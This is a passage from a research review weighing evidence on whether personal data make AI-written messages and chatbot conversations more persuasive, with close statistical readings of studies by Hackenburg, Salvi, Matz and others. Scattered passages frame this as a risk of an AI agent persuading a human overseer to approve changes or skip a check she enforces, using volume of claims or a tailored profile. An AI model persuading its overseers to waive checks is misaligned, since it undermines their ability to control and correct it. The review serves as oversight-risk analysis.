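By contrast, a smaller experiment found some benefit from targeting. During the 2020 election, Jacobs-Harukawa (2021), in *Does Microtargeting Work?*, showed people one of five ads against Joe Biden, chosen either at random or by a model's prediction. Among people who had no party and had not yet voted, targeting raised dislike of Biden by 8.7 points. Among partisans, it had no significant effect on average. Because the comparison was with random ads, part of the gain may come from showing the better ads more often. An effect found in one subgroup is also more likely to be due to chance than one found across the whole sample.

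### Why health messages show steadier gains

Researchers have studied tailored messages for longer in public health than in politics. *Does Tailoring Matter?* (Noar, Benac and Harris, 2007) combined 57 studies of printed health materials, with 58,454 participants in total. In a typical study, people fill in a questionnaire about a habit such as smoking, and a computer puts together a letter from prewritten passages that suit their answers. For example, a smoker who says she is afraid of gaining weight gets a passage about weight.

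In Noar's studies, the average correlation between receiving tailored material and the health outcome was 0.074. This is equivalent to a difference of about 0.15 standard deviations, or nearly 4 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 25. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues found a correlation more than twice as large, 0.17, when they compared messages matched to people's motives with generic messages. But Noar's studies aimed to change what people do, which is usually harder than changing what they think of a message.

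Neither average can be converted directly into a measure of amplification. Some of the health studies compared tailored material with generic material, and others compared it with nothing, so 0.074 partly reflects the benefit of receiving any material. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues separated their comparisons, but calculating amplification requires dividing by the generic message's effect, which a correlation with matching doesn't show.

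Publication bias could inflate both averages. Coppock and colleagues illustrate the problem with their own 59 experiments. If journals had published only the significant findings, readers would have seen four. One was a positive effect of more than half a unit on the five-point scale, or over 12 points out of 100. The other three were negative, one of them nearly as large. The average over all the experiments was about 1 point. Researchers could then have invented theories about why the ads worked in October and backfired in May, when the differences were mostly chance. Coppock and colleagues reported every experiment, and Hewitt and colleagues analyzed a complete archive. Researchers who combine separate studies in a meta-analysis can search for unpublished results and estimate how many are missing, but they can't be sure of finding them all.

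Even if publication bias explains part of the gap, there are good reasons for tailoring to work better in health than in politics. Many people in health studies already want to quit smoking or eat better, and the letter helps them do it. Voters haven't asked a campaign to change their views, and many have a party loyalty that makes them resist the message. An overseer could be in either position. Like the smoker, she may want help, in her case with understanding a change, but she has more reason to resist if the agent tries to persuade her to skip a check she is supposed to enforce.

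Health programs also use different data. In a questionnaire, people report the habit and what stands in the way of changing it, which a record of their party and age doesn't show. The computer can then respond to that obstacle, which is the content matching described earlier. Health programs may also contact people several times and adjust to their progress, while in most ad experiments people watch one video and give their opinion minutes later.

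The generic messages in the health studies may also have been weaker. Suppose a tailored letter moves people by 6 points, a standard leaflet by 3, and the best of ten carefully tested leaflets by 5. The amplification from the same letter is then 100% against the standard leaflet and 20% against the best one. Tappin and colleagues used the best generic message as the comparison in their main test, which few of the older health studies are likely to have done. A current AI model can write many generic versions and keep the best, so this comparison is also more relevant for judging how much it would gain from personal data about its reader.

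## Experiments on single messages written by AI

Soon after ChatGPT came out, researchers started testing whether personal data help a persuader more when it can write a new message for every reader. By mid-2024, three teams had published results that seemed to contradict each other. All three used models that are now several generations old.

### Early experiments with GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4

Matz and colleagues got most of their positive results without a generic message for comparison. In their first study, GPT-3 wrote pairs of iPhone ads for people at opposite ends of a personality trait, such as one ad for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and one for someone "reserved and quiet". Then 120 people marked on a scale which ad in each pair worked better. Extraverts leaned toward the extraverted ad, and the pattern was similar for openness and conscientiousness but not for agreeableness.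 Later studies covered sneakers, exercise and climate action. Of the paper's 33 tests, 20 gave a significant result. The effect largely persisted when the researchers told people that an AI had written the ads to suit different personalities.

Only the last study compared personalized ads with generic ones. ChatGPT wrote ads for a weekend in Rome and for Nike sneakers, tailored to the most distinctive personality trait of each of 297 people, as measured by a questionnaire months earlier. People who first saw the personalized Rome ad rated it 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who first saw a generic one, which is about 7 points out of 100. They also said they would pay $117 more for the trip. For the sneakers, the gains were 0.17 points and $5, and neither was statistically significant. Length may explain part of the Rome result, because the generic ad printed in the paper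 has about 70 words and the three personalized ones have roughly 95 to 120. One personalized ad also promises "the extraverted side of life", although the prompt told ChatGPT not to mention personality traits.

In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) had GPT-3 and ChatGPT reword real political ads from Facebook into two versions, one for people high in openness to experience and one for people low in it. For each model, about 800 British participants rated ten ads on a five-point scale of persuasiveness. With ChatGPT, ratings fell by 0.03 for each standard deviation of mismatch between the ad and the reader, which is less than 1 point on a 100-point scale. With GPT-3, they fell by 0.01, which just missed statistical significance. In the same analysis of the original ads, written by people, ratings fell by 0.07 and 0.08.

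Simchon and colleagues call these effects "rather small" but argue that they matter across large populations. In their simulation, replacing a typical mismatch with a perfect match would persuade another 2,490 of every 100,000 people. However, people count as persuaded if they rate an ad above the middle of the scale, which they can do without changing their view of the policy or their vote.

Hackenburg and Margetts measured opinions directly. In July 2023, they had GPT-4 write arguments of about 200 words on four political issues for American participants. The study had 8,587 participants, including a control group that read nothing. For most participants, the prompt contained between one and nine correct facts about them from a list of ten, including age, occupation, religion and party. A second group read a generic argument, and a third read an argument tailored to incorrect facts.

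The generic argument raised support for the position by 6.20 percentage points, the correctly personalized one by 4.83 and the falsely personalized one by 3.12. The amplification was therefore −22%, but the difference between the first two could easily be chance (P = 0.226). That P value implies a 95% interval of about −3.6 to +0.9 points for the effect of adding personal data. A gain of 3 points or an amplification much above 14% would be hard to reconcile with this result.

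The results behind this average differed widely between issues. Personalized arguments did significantly worse than generic ones on sanctions against China (by 4.7 points) and NATO (by 2.8 points). They did 1.7 points better on digital privacy, but that difference was not significant. On renewable energy, no argument had a clear effect, probably because nearly everyone already agreed.

Hackenburg and Margetts suggest three reasons why tailoring didn't help. The best argument for a policy may depend little on who is reading it. GPT-4 may also have misjudged what particular groups believe, or reduced each group to its most common view, so that a Democrat got an argument written for a stereotypical Democrat.

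### Donation appeals and phone ads

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) reports two more recent experiments, in which each participant received a 10-cent bonus to keep or divide among six cancer charities. Each charity had a post of at most 280 characters. GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from 2025, wrote half of the posts and people wrote the other half. Some posts were generic, some were tailored to the participant's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and some were tailored to the opposite profile.

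In the first study, with 658 participants, personalized posts did not raise significantly larger donations than generic ones, and falsely personalized posts did worse. In the second, with 642 participants, personalized posts received an average of 13.7% of the bonus, generic ones 11.1% and falsely personalized ones 11.0%. Personalized posts thus raised about 23% more money than generic ones. The study doesn't show what people would have given to a charity without any post, so this percentage doesn't measure how much personal data amplified persuasion. The bonus was also fixed, so giving more to one charity left less for the others or for the participant.

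It is unclear how much of this gain came from the AI posts, because the estimate combines them with human ones. The second study reused the AI posts from the first, so better AI writing can't explain why personalization worked the second time. The human posts were new. In the first study, people trained in behavioral science wrote for all kinds of readers. In the second, ordinary Americans wrote for people like themselves and competed for a prize, which may have produced better personalization. This explanation is a guess, because the researchers found no significant difference between human and AI posts in how much personalization increased donations.

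The ratings fit it fairly well, though. In the second study, readers rated the AI's personalized posts at 4.93 out of 7 and its generic posts at 4.94. Personalization also didn't significantly increase how many people liked the AI's posts, but it did for posts written by humans.

False personalization lowered the rating of the AI's posts to 4.55. On these ratings, an AI gains nothing from a perfect profile and loses about 6 points out of 100 with a wrong one. But the false profiles were wrong about almost everything. A religious conservative man of 60 got a post written for a young, secular, left-wing woman. An assistant that is wrong only about someone's age would probably lose much less.

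In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) showed 400 people one-line phone ads that GPT-3.5 or humans had written for readers high in either openness or neuroticism. People high in openness rated the AI's openness ad 4.14 out of 5, while other readers rated it 3.71. People high in neuroticism rated the AI's neuroticism ad lower than other readers did, but the difference was not significant.

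This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of matching, because both groups read the same ad and differed only in personality. People high in openness may simply be more interested in new phones. Similarly, in one of Matz and colleagues' studies, extraverts were willing to pay more for an iPhone whichever ad they read.

### What the personalized message competes with

The studies disagree less once we look at what each one compared.

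| Study | Model | Data about the reader | Outcome | Personalized compared with generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues, last study | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | One personality trait | Ratings and stated price | Gain for the Rome trip, no clear gain for sneakers |
| Simchon and colleagues | GPT-3, ChatGPT | Openness | Ratings | No generic AI message |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | GPT-4 | Demographics and politics | Opinion | −1.4 pp, not significant |
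| Argyle and colleagues | GPT-4 | Demographics and politics | Opinion | No clear gain |
| Caffier and colleagues | GPT-4.5 | Age, gender, politics, religiosity | Donations | No gain in one study, +2.6 pp of the bonus in the other (human and AI posts combined) |
| Meguellati and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Openness, neuroticism | Ratings | No generic message |

Many of the positive results come from comparing a message that suits the reader with one written for somebody else. This comparison can make personal data look useful even when they make a message less persuasive. In the experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts, generic arguments about NATO raised support by 8.37 pp. Arguments raised it by 5.62 pp if GPT-4 had correct facts about the reader and by 0.96 pp if it had incorrect ones (P < 0.001). Using correct facts was therefore a third less effective than using none, but without the generic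 group, accurate data could have appeared to make an argument nearly six times as persuasive.

Matz and colleagues acknowledge that most of their studies can't distinguish a benefit of matching messages to people from a penalty for mismatching them. This is a serious limitation because a persuader with no data can avoid the penalty by sending everyone a generic message.

The choice of comparison can't explain everything, since the personalized Rome ad beat a generic one. Some other difference between the studies must account for that result.

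### Ratings of persuasiveness and changes of mind

The results may differ partly because some studies measured ratings of a message and others measured opinions or donations. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments in which the style of a fundraising chatbot changed people's trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on their donations. It therefore treats ratings of persuasiveness and changes in opinion as separate outcomes.

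The personalization studies also show signs of a gap between how persuasive people find a message and how much it changes their views or choices. In one of the more careful studies by Matz and colleagues, each of 320 people saw only one iPhone ad and one climate speech. People rated both messages as more effective when they were matched to them, but matching had no significant effect on how much they would pay or donate. Readers in the experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts also noticed the tailoring to some extent. Those who read a personalized argument were 4.3 percentage points more likely than those who read a generic one to say it would persuade someone "somewhat similar" to them, but their own opinions moved no further.

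Simchon and colleagues defend using ratings of persuasiveness by citing a meta-analysis in which such ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with attitudes or intentions. Ratings are therefore informative, but they leave more than 80% of the variation in those outcomes unexplained. A difference of less than 1 point in ratings, like the one they found for ChatGPT, is too small to show whether anyone's opinion changed.

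However, ratings don't always favor personalization. In the second donation study, personalized posts raised more money, although the AI's own personalized posts got no better ratings. The personalized Rome ad did better on both ratings and stated price. The outcome measure therefore probably explains only part of why some studies found a gain and others didn't. Live advertising tests behavior more realistically, and *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?* reports no significant gain in engagement from personalized ads on Meta's platforms.

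### Psychological and demographic data

Proponents of psychological matching expected Hackenburg and Margetts to find no benefit from personal data, since GPT-4 had only demographic and political facts. The experiments in the table can't settle whether the type of data matters, because those that used personality tended to test messages about products and measure ratings, while those that used demographics tended to test political messages and measure opinions. A fair test would give the same model personality scores for some people and demographic facts for others, and keep the topic, prompt and outcome the same.

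In a climate study by Matz and colleagues, ChatGPT wrote five appeals for climate action, each for people who care most about one moral value, such as fairness or loyalty. Readers divided 100 points among the appeals according to how persuasive they found them. Their scores on a long moral values questionnaire predicted preferences for the matching appeals for fairness, authority and loyalty (standardized effects of 0.25, 0.22 and 0.17), but not for care and purity. A single question about whether they were liberal or conservative predicted preferences about as well (0.22). For this topic, the questionnaire therefore had little advantage over a political label that campaigns can easily obtain.

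Giving GPT-4 more facts about each person didn't clearly make its arguments more persuasive either. Hackenburg and Margetts estimated that each additional attribute raised the effect of a personalized argument by 0.13 percentage points (P = 0.20). Going from one attribute to nine would therefore add about 1 point, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.6 to 2.6. A fuller profile might still help, even though the personalized arguments as a whole were no better than the generic one.

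Models may also have trouble using rich data. Matz and colleagues first tried giving ChatGPT a full personality profile for each person. It wrote separate sentences for openness, extraversion and conscientiousness rather than combining them into an appeal to a single person, so the team used one trait instead. Newer models can probably combine such details better, but none of the experiments in the table tested personalization with a model released after 2025.

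Some effects may only appear over several messages. In *Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (2026), 90 people judged AI-written messages that encouraged them to exercise. Matching a message to the reader's personality made no difference to how they judged it. But people who had seen more matched messages had a different overall impression of the system. The study measured perceptions, not exercise, so it doesn't show that the messages became more persuasive. Still, an experiment in which each person reads one message would miss any benefit that builds up with use.

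### How strong the generic message is

The studies used very different prompts for their generic messages. Matz and colleagues asked ChatGPT to "Write a short ad for a weekend getaway to Rome". Hackenburg and Margetts told GPT-4 that it was an expert in political persuasion and should choose its arguments, tone and style to be as persuasive as possible. A personalized message can more easily outperform a generic one written from the first kind of prompt. The subject may also affect how much personalization helps. An ad for a trip to Rome can stress museums, nightlife or food, depending on the reader, but a pair of sneakers has fewer features to choose from.

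The results by issue in Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment seem to support this explanation, but chance could also produce them. The generic argument had its largest effect on China (11.9 pp), followed by NATO (8.4 pp) and digital privacy (6.4 pp). Personalization did worst on China, better on NATO, and best on digital privacy. If the people who read the generic argument on China happened to be unusually receptive, the generic effect would be larger and personalization would look worse. This is quite possible, because only about 340 people per issue read the generic argument.

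Their average of 6.2 pp for a generic argument is typical of AI models from that period. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested untailored messages from 24 models on 10 issues with 25,982 Americans. A model of average size moved opinion by 5.77 pp.

Individual messages varied in how well they persuaded, with a standard deviation of 3.4 percentage points after accounting for the issue and the model. A persuader that could find the best of ten such messages by testing them would gain about 5 points over picking one at random, without knowing anything about the reader. This figure is optimistic because tests are imperfect and the smallest models wrote some incoherent messages that widened the spread. It is still several times the 0.9 points at the top of the interval for the effect of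 personal data in Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment.

Better models could make personal data more useful by guessing more accurately what would move a particular person, or less useful by writing generic messages that leave less room for improvement. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the largest models of 2024 were barely more persuasive than much smaller ones that could already write a coherent argument on the assigned topic. They estimated that a model with 3 trillion parameters, ten times the size they assumed for the largest ones they tested, would add less than 1 point. This estimate covers only the effect of size, and models have since also improved through better training.

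Meguellati and colleagues also tested newer models on untailored ads. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 wrote phone ads around general principles of persuasion, such as expert endorsement or popularity, and an image generator supplied the pictures. Of 800 people, 59.1% preferred the AI's ad to a human one. The paper presents this as progress from matching humans at personalization to beating them at persuasion in general. However, this second study also changed the models, added AI images and had a researcher pick the best version of each ad, so the result doesn't show that generic ads work better than personalized ones.

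### What the 2025 meta-analysis could measure

Pooling studies can help when each one is too small to detect a gain of a point or two. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 estimates from 7 studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no average difference between AI and human persuaders. The AI's advantage was 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.09. On a scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, that is half a point, with an interval from about −1.2 to 2.3.

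The meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues is a useful summary of early models, since five of its seven estimates for single messages come from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Results differed far more between studies than chance would explain, so the average is a poor guide to any particular system. When the researchers tried to explain these differences by model, topic and format, conversations did better than single messages. But they warn that fitting so many factors to 12 estimates may have found patterns in noise.

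The meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues contains very little evidence on personal data. Only one of its seven studies, the debate experiment by Salvi and colleagues, personalized its messages. That study used conversations rather than single messages, and it supplied only one estimate for an AI with personal data. The meta-analysis also included only comparisons of AI with humans, which don't isolate the effect of the data. Hölbling and colleagues list personalization first among the topics that need more research.

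Only two experiments in the table, one by Hackenburg and Margetts and one by Argyle and colleagues, have all three groups needed to calculate amplification (personalized, generic and control). Both tested GPT-4 on American political issues.

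## Experiments on conversations with AI

Personal data may add less to persuasion in a conversation than in a single message, because people also reveal information about themselves in their replies. But it might add more, since a chatbot with a profile can start with the right argument and use the profile over several turns.

### A debate experiment and its correction

Salvi and colleagues ran the best-known test of how personal data affects persuasion in conversation. Their 900 American participants reported their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers then gave each person a random opponent, either GPT-4 or another participant, along with a topic such as school uniforms and a side to defend. In some debates, the opponent could see the participant's six answers. Each debate had a timed opening, rebuttal and conclusion. Participants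 rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

People who debated GPT-4 when it had their personal data had 81.2% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterward than people who debated a human without such data (95% interval 26.0% to 160.7%). When GPT-4 had no personal data either, the odds were 21.9% higher than with a human (interval −16.2% to 77.3%). Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives 1.487, so the best estimate is that giving GPT-4 the data raised the odds by 48.7%.

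The original paper reported this difference as statistically significant (P = 0.04) because of a calculation error. In *Author Correction*, published in September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues give an interval from −2.9% to 127.6% and a P value of 0.07. They now say that this comparison alone can't establish an advantage for personalized GPT-4 over the generic version, and advise caution in crediting personalization for GPT-4's success.

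The interval also shows how large an effect the experiment could have detected. On a logarithmic scale, the odds ratio of 1.487 becomes 0.397, and its interval runs from −0.029 to 0.822, a width of 0.85. A 95% interval is 3.92 standard errors wide (the standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate), so the standard error is about 0.22. A study has an 80% chance of a significant result if the true effect is about 2.8 standard errors, which here is 0.61, or an 84% rise in the odds. The experiment could therefore reliably detect a benefit from six demographic facts only if that benefit was larger than GPT-4's whole measured advantage over a human opponent.

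Only 300 of the participants debated GPT-4, half with personal data and half without. The researchers would have needed about 3,300 to reliably detect a 20% rise in the odds. A P value of 0.07 is only slightly weaker evidence than one of 0.04, so the correction matters less than the width of the interval, which was already wide before it. Personal data may have had no effect or may have more than doubled the odds.

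This estimate can be roughly converted to the scale used in the other studies. In a simpler analysis, Salvi and colleagues found that GPT-4 with personal data moved people 0.36 points further than a human did on the five-point scale, or 9 points out of 100. If the data account for the same share of that lead as they do in log odds, they contributed about 6 points, with an interval from just below zero to about 12. The best estimate is therefore large but very uncertain.

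Amplification cannot be calculated because every participant debated and there was no control group. Participants' opinions also tended to move away from their opponent's position in every condition except GPT-4 with personal data, perhaps because they had to defend a side. The effect without personal data may therefore have been zero or negative.

When GPT-4 received personal data, it also received an instruction to "astutely use this information" to make its arguments more persuasive, so part of any gain could come from the instruction. The researchers found no meaningful difference in writing style between the personalized and generic debates, and suspect that GPT-4 used the data to choose which points to raise.

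The correction keeps another claim, that GPT-4 used personal information more effectively than humans did. Human opponents with personal data did slightly worse than those without it, with an odds ratio of 0.843. Dividing GPT-4's odds ratio of 1.487 by 0.843 gives 1.76, and the published intervals imply a P value of about 0.05 for that ratio, so this claim is borderline too. The human opponents also had to read the profile and work out how to use it under a time limit.

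### A gain of less than half a point

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments that could detect much smaller effects. In total, the experiments involved 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, wrote down their reasons, talked with a model that tried to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. The conversations averaged nine minutes and about seven turns. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

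The researchers tried three ways of using personal data. The simplest was to add the participant's initial rating and written reasons to the model's prompt. They also fine-tuned models (trained them further) on earlier conversations that had persuaded people, about half of which came with data on the person. These data included the rating and reasons plus nine other facts, such as age, party, political knowledge and trust in AI. Finally, they trained a separate reward model to predict how persuasive a reply would be. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. For a random half of these conversations, the reward model could use the person's data.

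Personal data added an average of 0.43 percentage points to the persuasive effect across all methods and studies (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64). No method gained more than 1 point in any study. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, an extra 0.43 points moves about 7 in every 1,000 people across the midpoint of the scale.

Amplification is the gain from personal data divided by the effect of conversations without it. The average condition had an effect of 9.4 pp. If about half of those conversations used personal data, the average effect without it was about 9.2 pp and the amplification was 4.7%. A basic prompt, containing only an instruction to be as persuasive as possible, had an effect of 8.34 pp, and using that as the baseline gives 5.2%. Both estimates are about 5%, and the interval around the gain gives a range of roughly 2% to 8%.

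Other changes to the same systems usually mattered more:

| Change | Added effect |
|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message, GPT-4.5 | 3.60 pp |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message, GPT-4o | 2.94 pp |
| Reward model, open-source models | 2.32 pp |
| Instruction to supply facts and evidence, compared with the basic prompt | 2.29 pp |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 pp |
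| Reward model, commercial models | 0.63 pp |
| Personal data | 0.43 pp |

Instructing the model to supply facts increased persuasion by 27% over the basic prompt, and this instruction requires no knowledge of the reader. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared prompts, each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with a further 0.30 percentage points of persuasion. By that estimate, giving the model a profile of the reader added as much persuasion as one or two extra claims.

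Two of the prompts instructed the model to adapt to the listener in other ways. "Moral reframing" meant connecting the position to the listener's moral values, and "deep canvassing" meant drawing out the listener's views before arguing. Both did significantly worse than the basic prompt, possibly because a chatbot that uses its first turns to ask questions has fewer left for evidence.

### Why the profile added so little

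The written reasons should have been useful for content matching, because they show what a person's opinion depends on. But people who have just written down their reasons will probably repeat them when a chatbot challenges their opinion, so the generic chatbot could respond to the same reasons a turn later. The 0.43 points may therefore mostly measure the benefit of having the reasons earlier.

These experiments can't show how much the chatbots gained from what people told them during the conversation. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than written messages, and some of that advantage could come from adapting to the person. But some could also come from length, since a seven-turn conversation has room for many more facts than a 200-word message. Argyle and colleagues found no clear benefit from conversation, but they designed their conversations to make people think harder about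 the issue, which may have left less room for evidence. To isolate the effect of adapting, researchers could compare a normal chatbot with one that makes the same claims in a fixed order whatever the person says.

The methods may also have used the data poorly. The reward model chose among replies that followed a single strategy, so it couldn't use someone's profile to switch from statistics to stories. Hackenburg and colleagues say that a reward model free to choose between strategies would probably persuade better, and personal data might help it more.

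Still, the theory predicts a gain of this size if people differ little in which arguments move them. In the earlier calculation, a model that chose among 10 to 100 equally good messages, with weak predictions of how each person would respond, gained 0.33 to 0.53 points. That calculation assumed that individual differences between messages had a standard deviation of 1 point. Nobody has measured this standard deviation for AI conversations, so the match could be a coincidence.

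### An election trial with a generic chatbot

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), tested chatbots before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. According to Yazan and colleagues, the chatbots in three experiments tailored their answers to participants' stated political preferences, and personalization was the most effective strategy in a post hoc analysis. Such an analysis can easily mislead, because people who tell a chatbot more about themselves give it more to personalize with and may also be more willing to change their minds.

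One version of the chatbot in the Polish experiment did not personalize. With the standard chatbot, participants were 9.5 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Rafał Trzaskowski if it had argued for him rather than for his rival, Karol Nawrocki. The equivalent effect for Nawrocki was 6.3 points. Neither effect differed significantly when the chatbot did not personalize. But the interval around the 9.5-point effect runs from 4.5 to 14.4, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of several points.

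The result for turnout was different. The standard chatbot raised Trzaskowski supporters' stated likelihood of voting by 4.4 points when it argued for him. Without personalization, the effect was 5.2 points lower (95% interval 1.0 to 9.4), enough to eliminate it. This is the best evidence in the Polish experiment that personal data increases persuasion, but there is a reason to doubt it. Two other altered chatbots also did worse than the standard one, by 3.6 points when avoiding facts and by 6.0 in a condition the researchers call non-specific. Lin and colleagues compared all three with the same group, so if that group happened to respond unusually well, every alteration would appear to reduce the effect. Nawrocki's supporters showed no such pattern, and even the standard chatbot did not raise their likelihood of voting.

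Facts made a clearer difference in the part of the Canadian experiment about Pierre Poilievre. The standard chatbot raised the share of people who said they would vote for him by 9.8 points, and the effect was 6.9 points lower when the chatbot avoided facts and evidence. For Mark Carney, avoiding facts made no significant difference to vote choice.

*Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of how personalization affects decisions made with AI, calls the evidence from conversations mixed. It contrasts the debate experiment by Salvi and colleagues with larger studies in which other methods mattered more. But the debate result it cites is GPT-4's advantage over human opponents. The corrected comparison with generic GPT-4 is consistent with the larger studies because its interval for the change in odds is so wide, from −2.9% to 127.6%. A gain of 0.43 points corresponds to a rise of perhaps 3% to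 5% in the odds, well inside that interval.

### Two small studies

*Sensed but Not Told* reports a much larger effect from an unusual kind of personal data, measurements of heart rate and pupil size. In this experiment, 24 people wearing virtual reality headsets each had four short conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against their opinions. In two of the conversations, the model received these measurements at each turn. The participants learned about this only halfway through.

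Before they knew, participants rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had the measurements. Across all conversations, the measurements were associated with an extra shift in opinion toward the chatbot's side of 0.57 points, or 9.5 points out of 100 (with an interval of 1 to 18). Opinions moved toward the chatbot in 53% of the conversations with measurements and 26% of those without.

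These differences may come from the model's instructions rather than the data. In the main experiment, the model that received the measurements was also told to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and adapt its reply, while the comparison model received neither the measurements nor these instructions. In a pilot that separated the two, judges saw adaptation to emotion in nearly every reply when the model had both measurements and instructions, in 15% when it had only the instructions, and in 3% when it had only the measurements.

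The chatbot also asked questions less often when it had the measurements and instructions. 68% of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% without them. If people find direct statements more convincing than questions, a chatbot with no sensors could gain the same advantage by asking fewer questions. An experiment could test this by giving the model the same instructions and someone else's heart rate.

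Timm, Talele and Haimes (2025), in *Tailored Truths*, found the opposite with 33 participants and GPT-4o-mini, a small model. Debates that used demographic facts and personality scores moved opinions by 0.48 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.78 for debates that did not. Each figure has a margin of error of almost half a point, so the personal data could have made the model more or less persuasive. In the personalized debates, the model used much of its limited space to express empathy and restate the participant's opinion.

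The version that did best, at 1.15 points, had several copies of the model plan each reply together, combining personal data with invented statistics. Timm and colleagues suggest that joint planning helped the model focus on the one or two traits that mattered. However, they did not test joint planning without personal data, so the planning alone could explain the improvement.

### How AI beat expert persuaders

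*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Their human opponents included debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of major international competitions. These debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. In the first two studies, the AI moved opinions by 13.9 percentage points compared with a chat about a neutral topic. None of the 275 people who competed against it in those studies had a higher estimated effect.

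The AI seems to have done this with very little personal data. The methods description lists no profile of the listener among the AI's inputs. The models had instructions to persuade by providing information, and the listeners were strangers, so any personal data the models had presumably came from the conversation.

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's advantage to the quantity of information it provided. The AI wrote 294-word replies almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its effect fell by 4.2 points. It then did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in how far they moved opinions. After adjusting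 for the number of claims, the researchers found no significant difference between AI and humans.

This is good evidence that an AI's advantage depends on how much it can write, but weaker evidence that the claims themselves cause that advantage, because the limit changed the length of the replies and the delay as well as the number of claims. Listeners also felt less understood by the limited AI. Their ratings of this fell by about 7 points out of 100, while their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell by about 12.

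Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and listeners mostly could not tell when a persuader was making things up. An overseer who can check the claims might respond differently.

Human persuaders who said they had relied more on stories, their partner's values, or questions and listening than on facts were no more persuasive than the others. They reported this more personal approach in 71% of the human conversations. However, the persuaders chose their own approach, so those who avoided facts may have had fewer facts to offer.

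Claude Opus 4.6 also raised more in donations than professional fundraisers did. Each asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the fundraisers increased donations by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The AI had been instructed to explain concretely what a donation achieves.

### Could quantity replace personal data?

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three reasons why the number of claims might matter. Each claim may add a little persuasion, people may take a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case, or more claims may make it likelier that a listener hears the argument that appeals to them most. If the last explanation is right, making many claims can substitute for using personal data to choose the right one.

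Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent has 37 arguments for a change, and that only one of them will convince any given reviewer, with the convincing argument varying from person to person. If the agent presents all 37, it always succeeds, and personal data add nothing. If it has room for only 12 and picks them at random, it succeeds 32% of the time. With the same limit, an agent that knows which argument will convince each reviewer always succeeds, so personal data triple its success rate.

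The estimates from the conversation trials partly fit this idea. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, and the chatbot in the headset study could use at most two sentences per reply. The estimated effect of personal data was large in both studies. It was tiny in the trials with 76,977 people, where the chatbots could write freely.

But the two studies with short replies were small, and both added instructions along with the data. Single messages are also short, and personal data did not make the 200-word arguments that Hackenburg and Margetts tested more persuasive. A better test would compare long and short replies from the same model, each with and without a profile. It would help in judging approval requests, since an overseer may read only a few lines before she decides.

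Personal data might also help an AI choose whom to persuade. The expert trials examined 14 characteristics of the listeners, and the AI's lead over humans clearly depended on only two of them. The lead was 8.7 points among people who started out less favorable to the position and 3.7 among those who started out more favorable. It was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. These are leads over human persuaders, so they don't directly show who is easiest for an AI to persuade. The lead was still substantial among the better informed, so an agent would add only a little to it by seeking out people who know less.

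### Long histories, private records and repeated contact

All these experiments used much less personal data than an assistant at work could collect. Participants filled in a short questionnaire, explained an opinion or wore a sensor, usually less than an hour before the researchers measured the result. None of the chatbots had access to a person's email, calendar or past decisions. The reward model in the trials by Hackenburg and colleagues learned what tends to persuade people in general from 56,283 conversations, but it had no long record of what had persuaded each participant.

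*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on stored history. In the study, 992 people talked with a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The chatbot received a summary of all earlier conversations for one group, and a summary of a long questionnaire on the person's life, habits and psychology for another. For a control group, it kept no information from one day to the next. The chatbot had no hidden goal, so the study measured reactions to advice, not persuasion toward a position.

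Participants noticed the personalization, but it had no clear effect on most outcomes. Each day they felt closer to the chatbot and found it more competent and useful, at about the same rate whether or not it remembered them. If everyone had been given a chatbot with a memory, researchers could easily have attributed the effects of familiarity to the memory.

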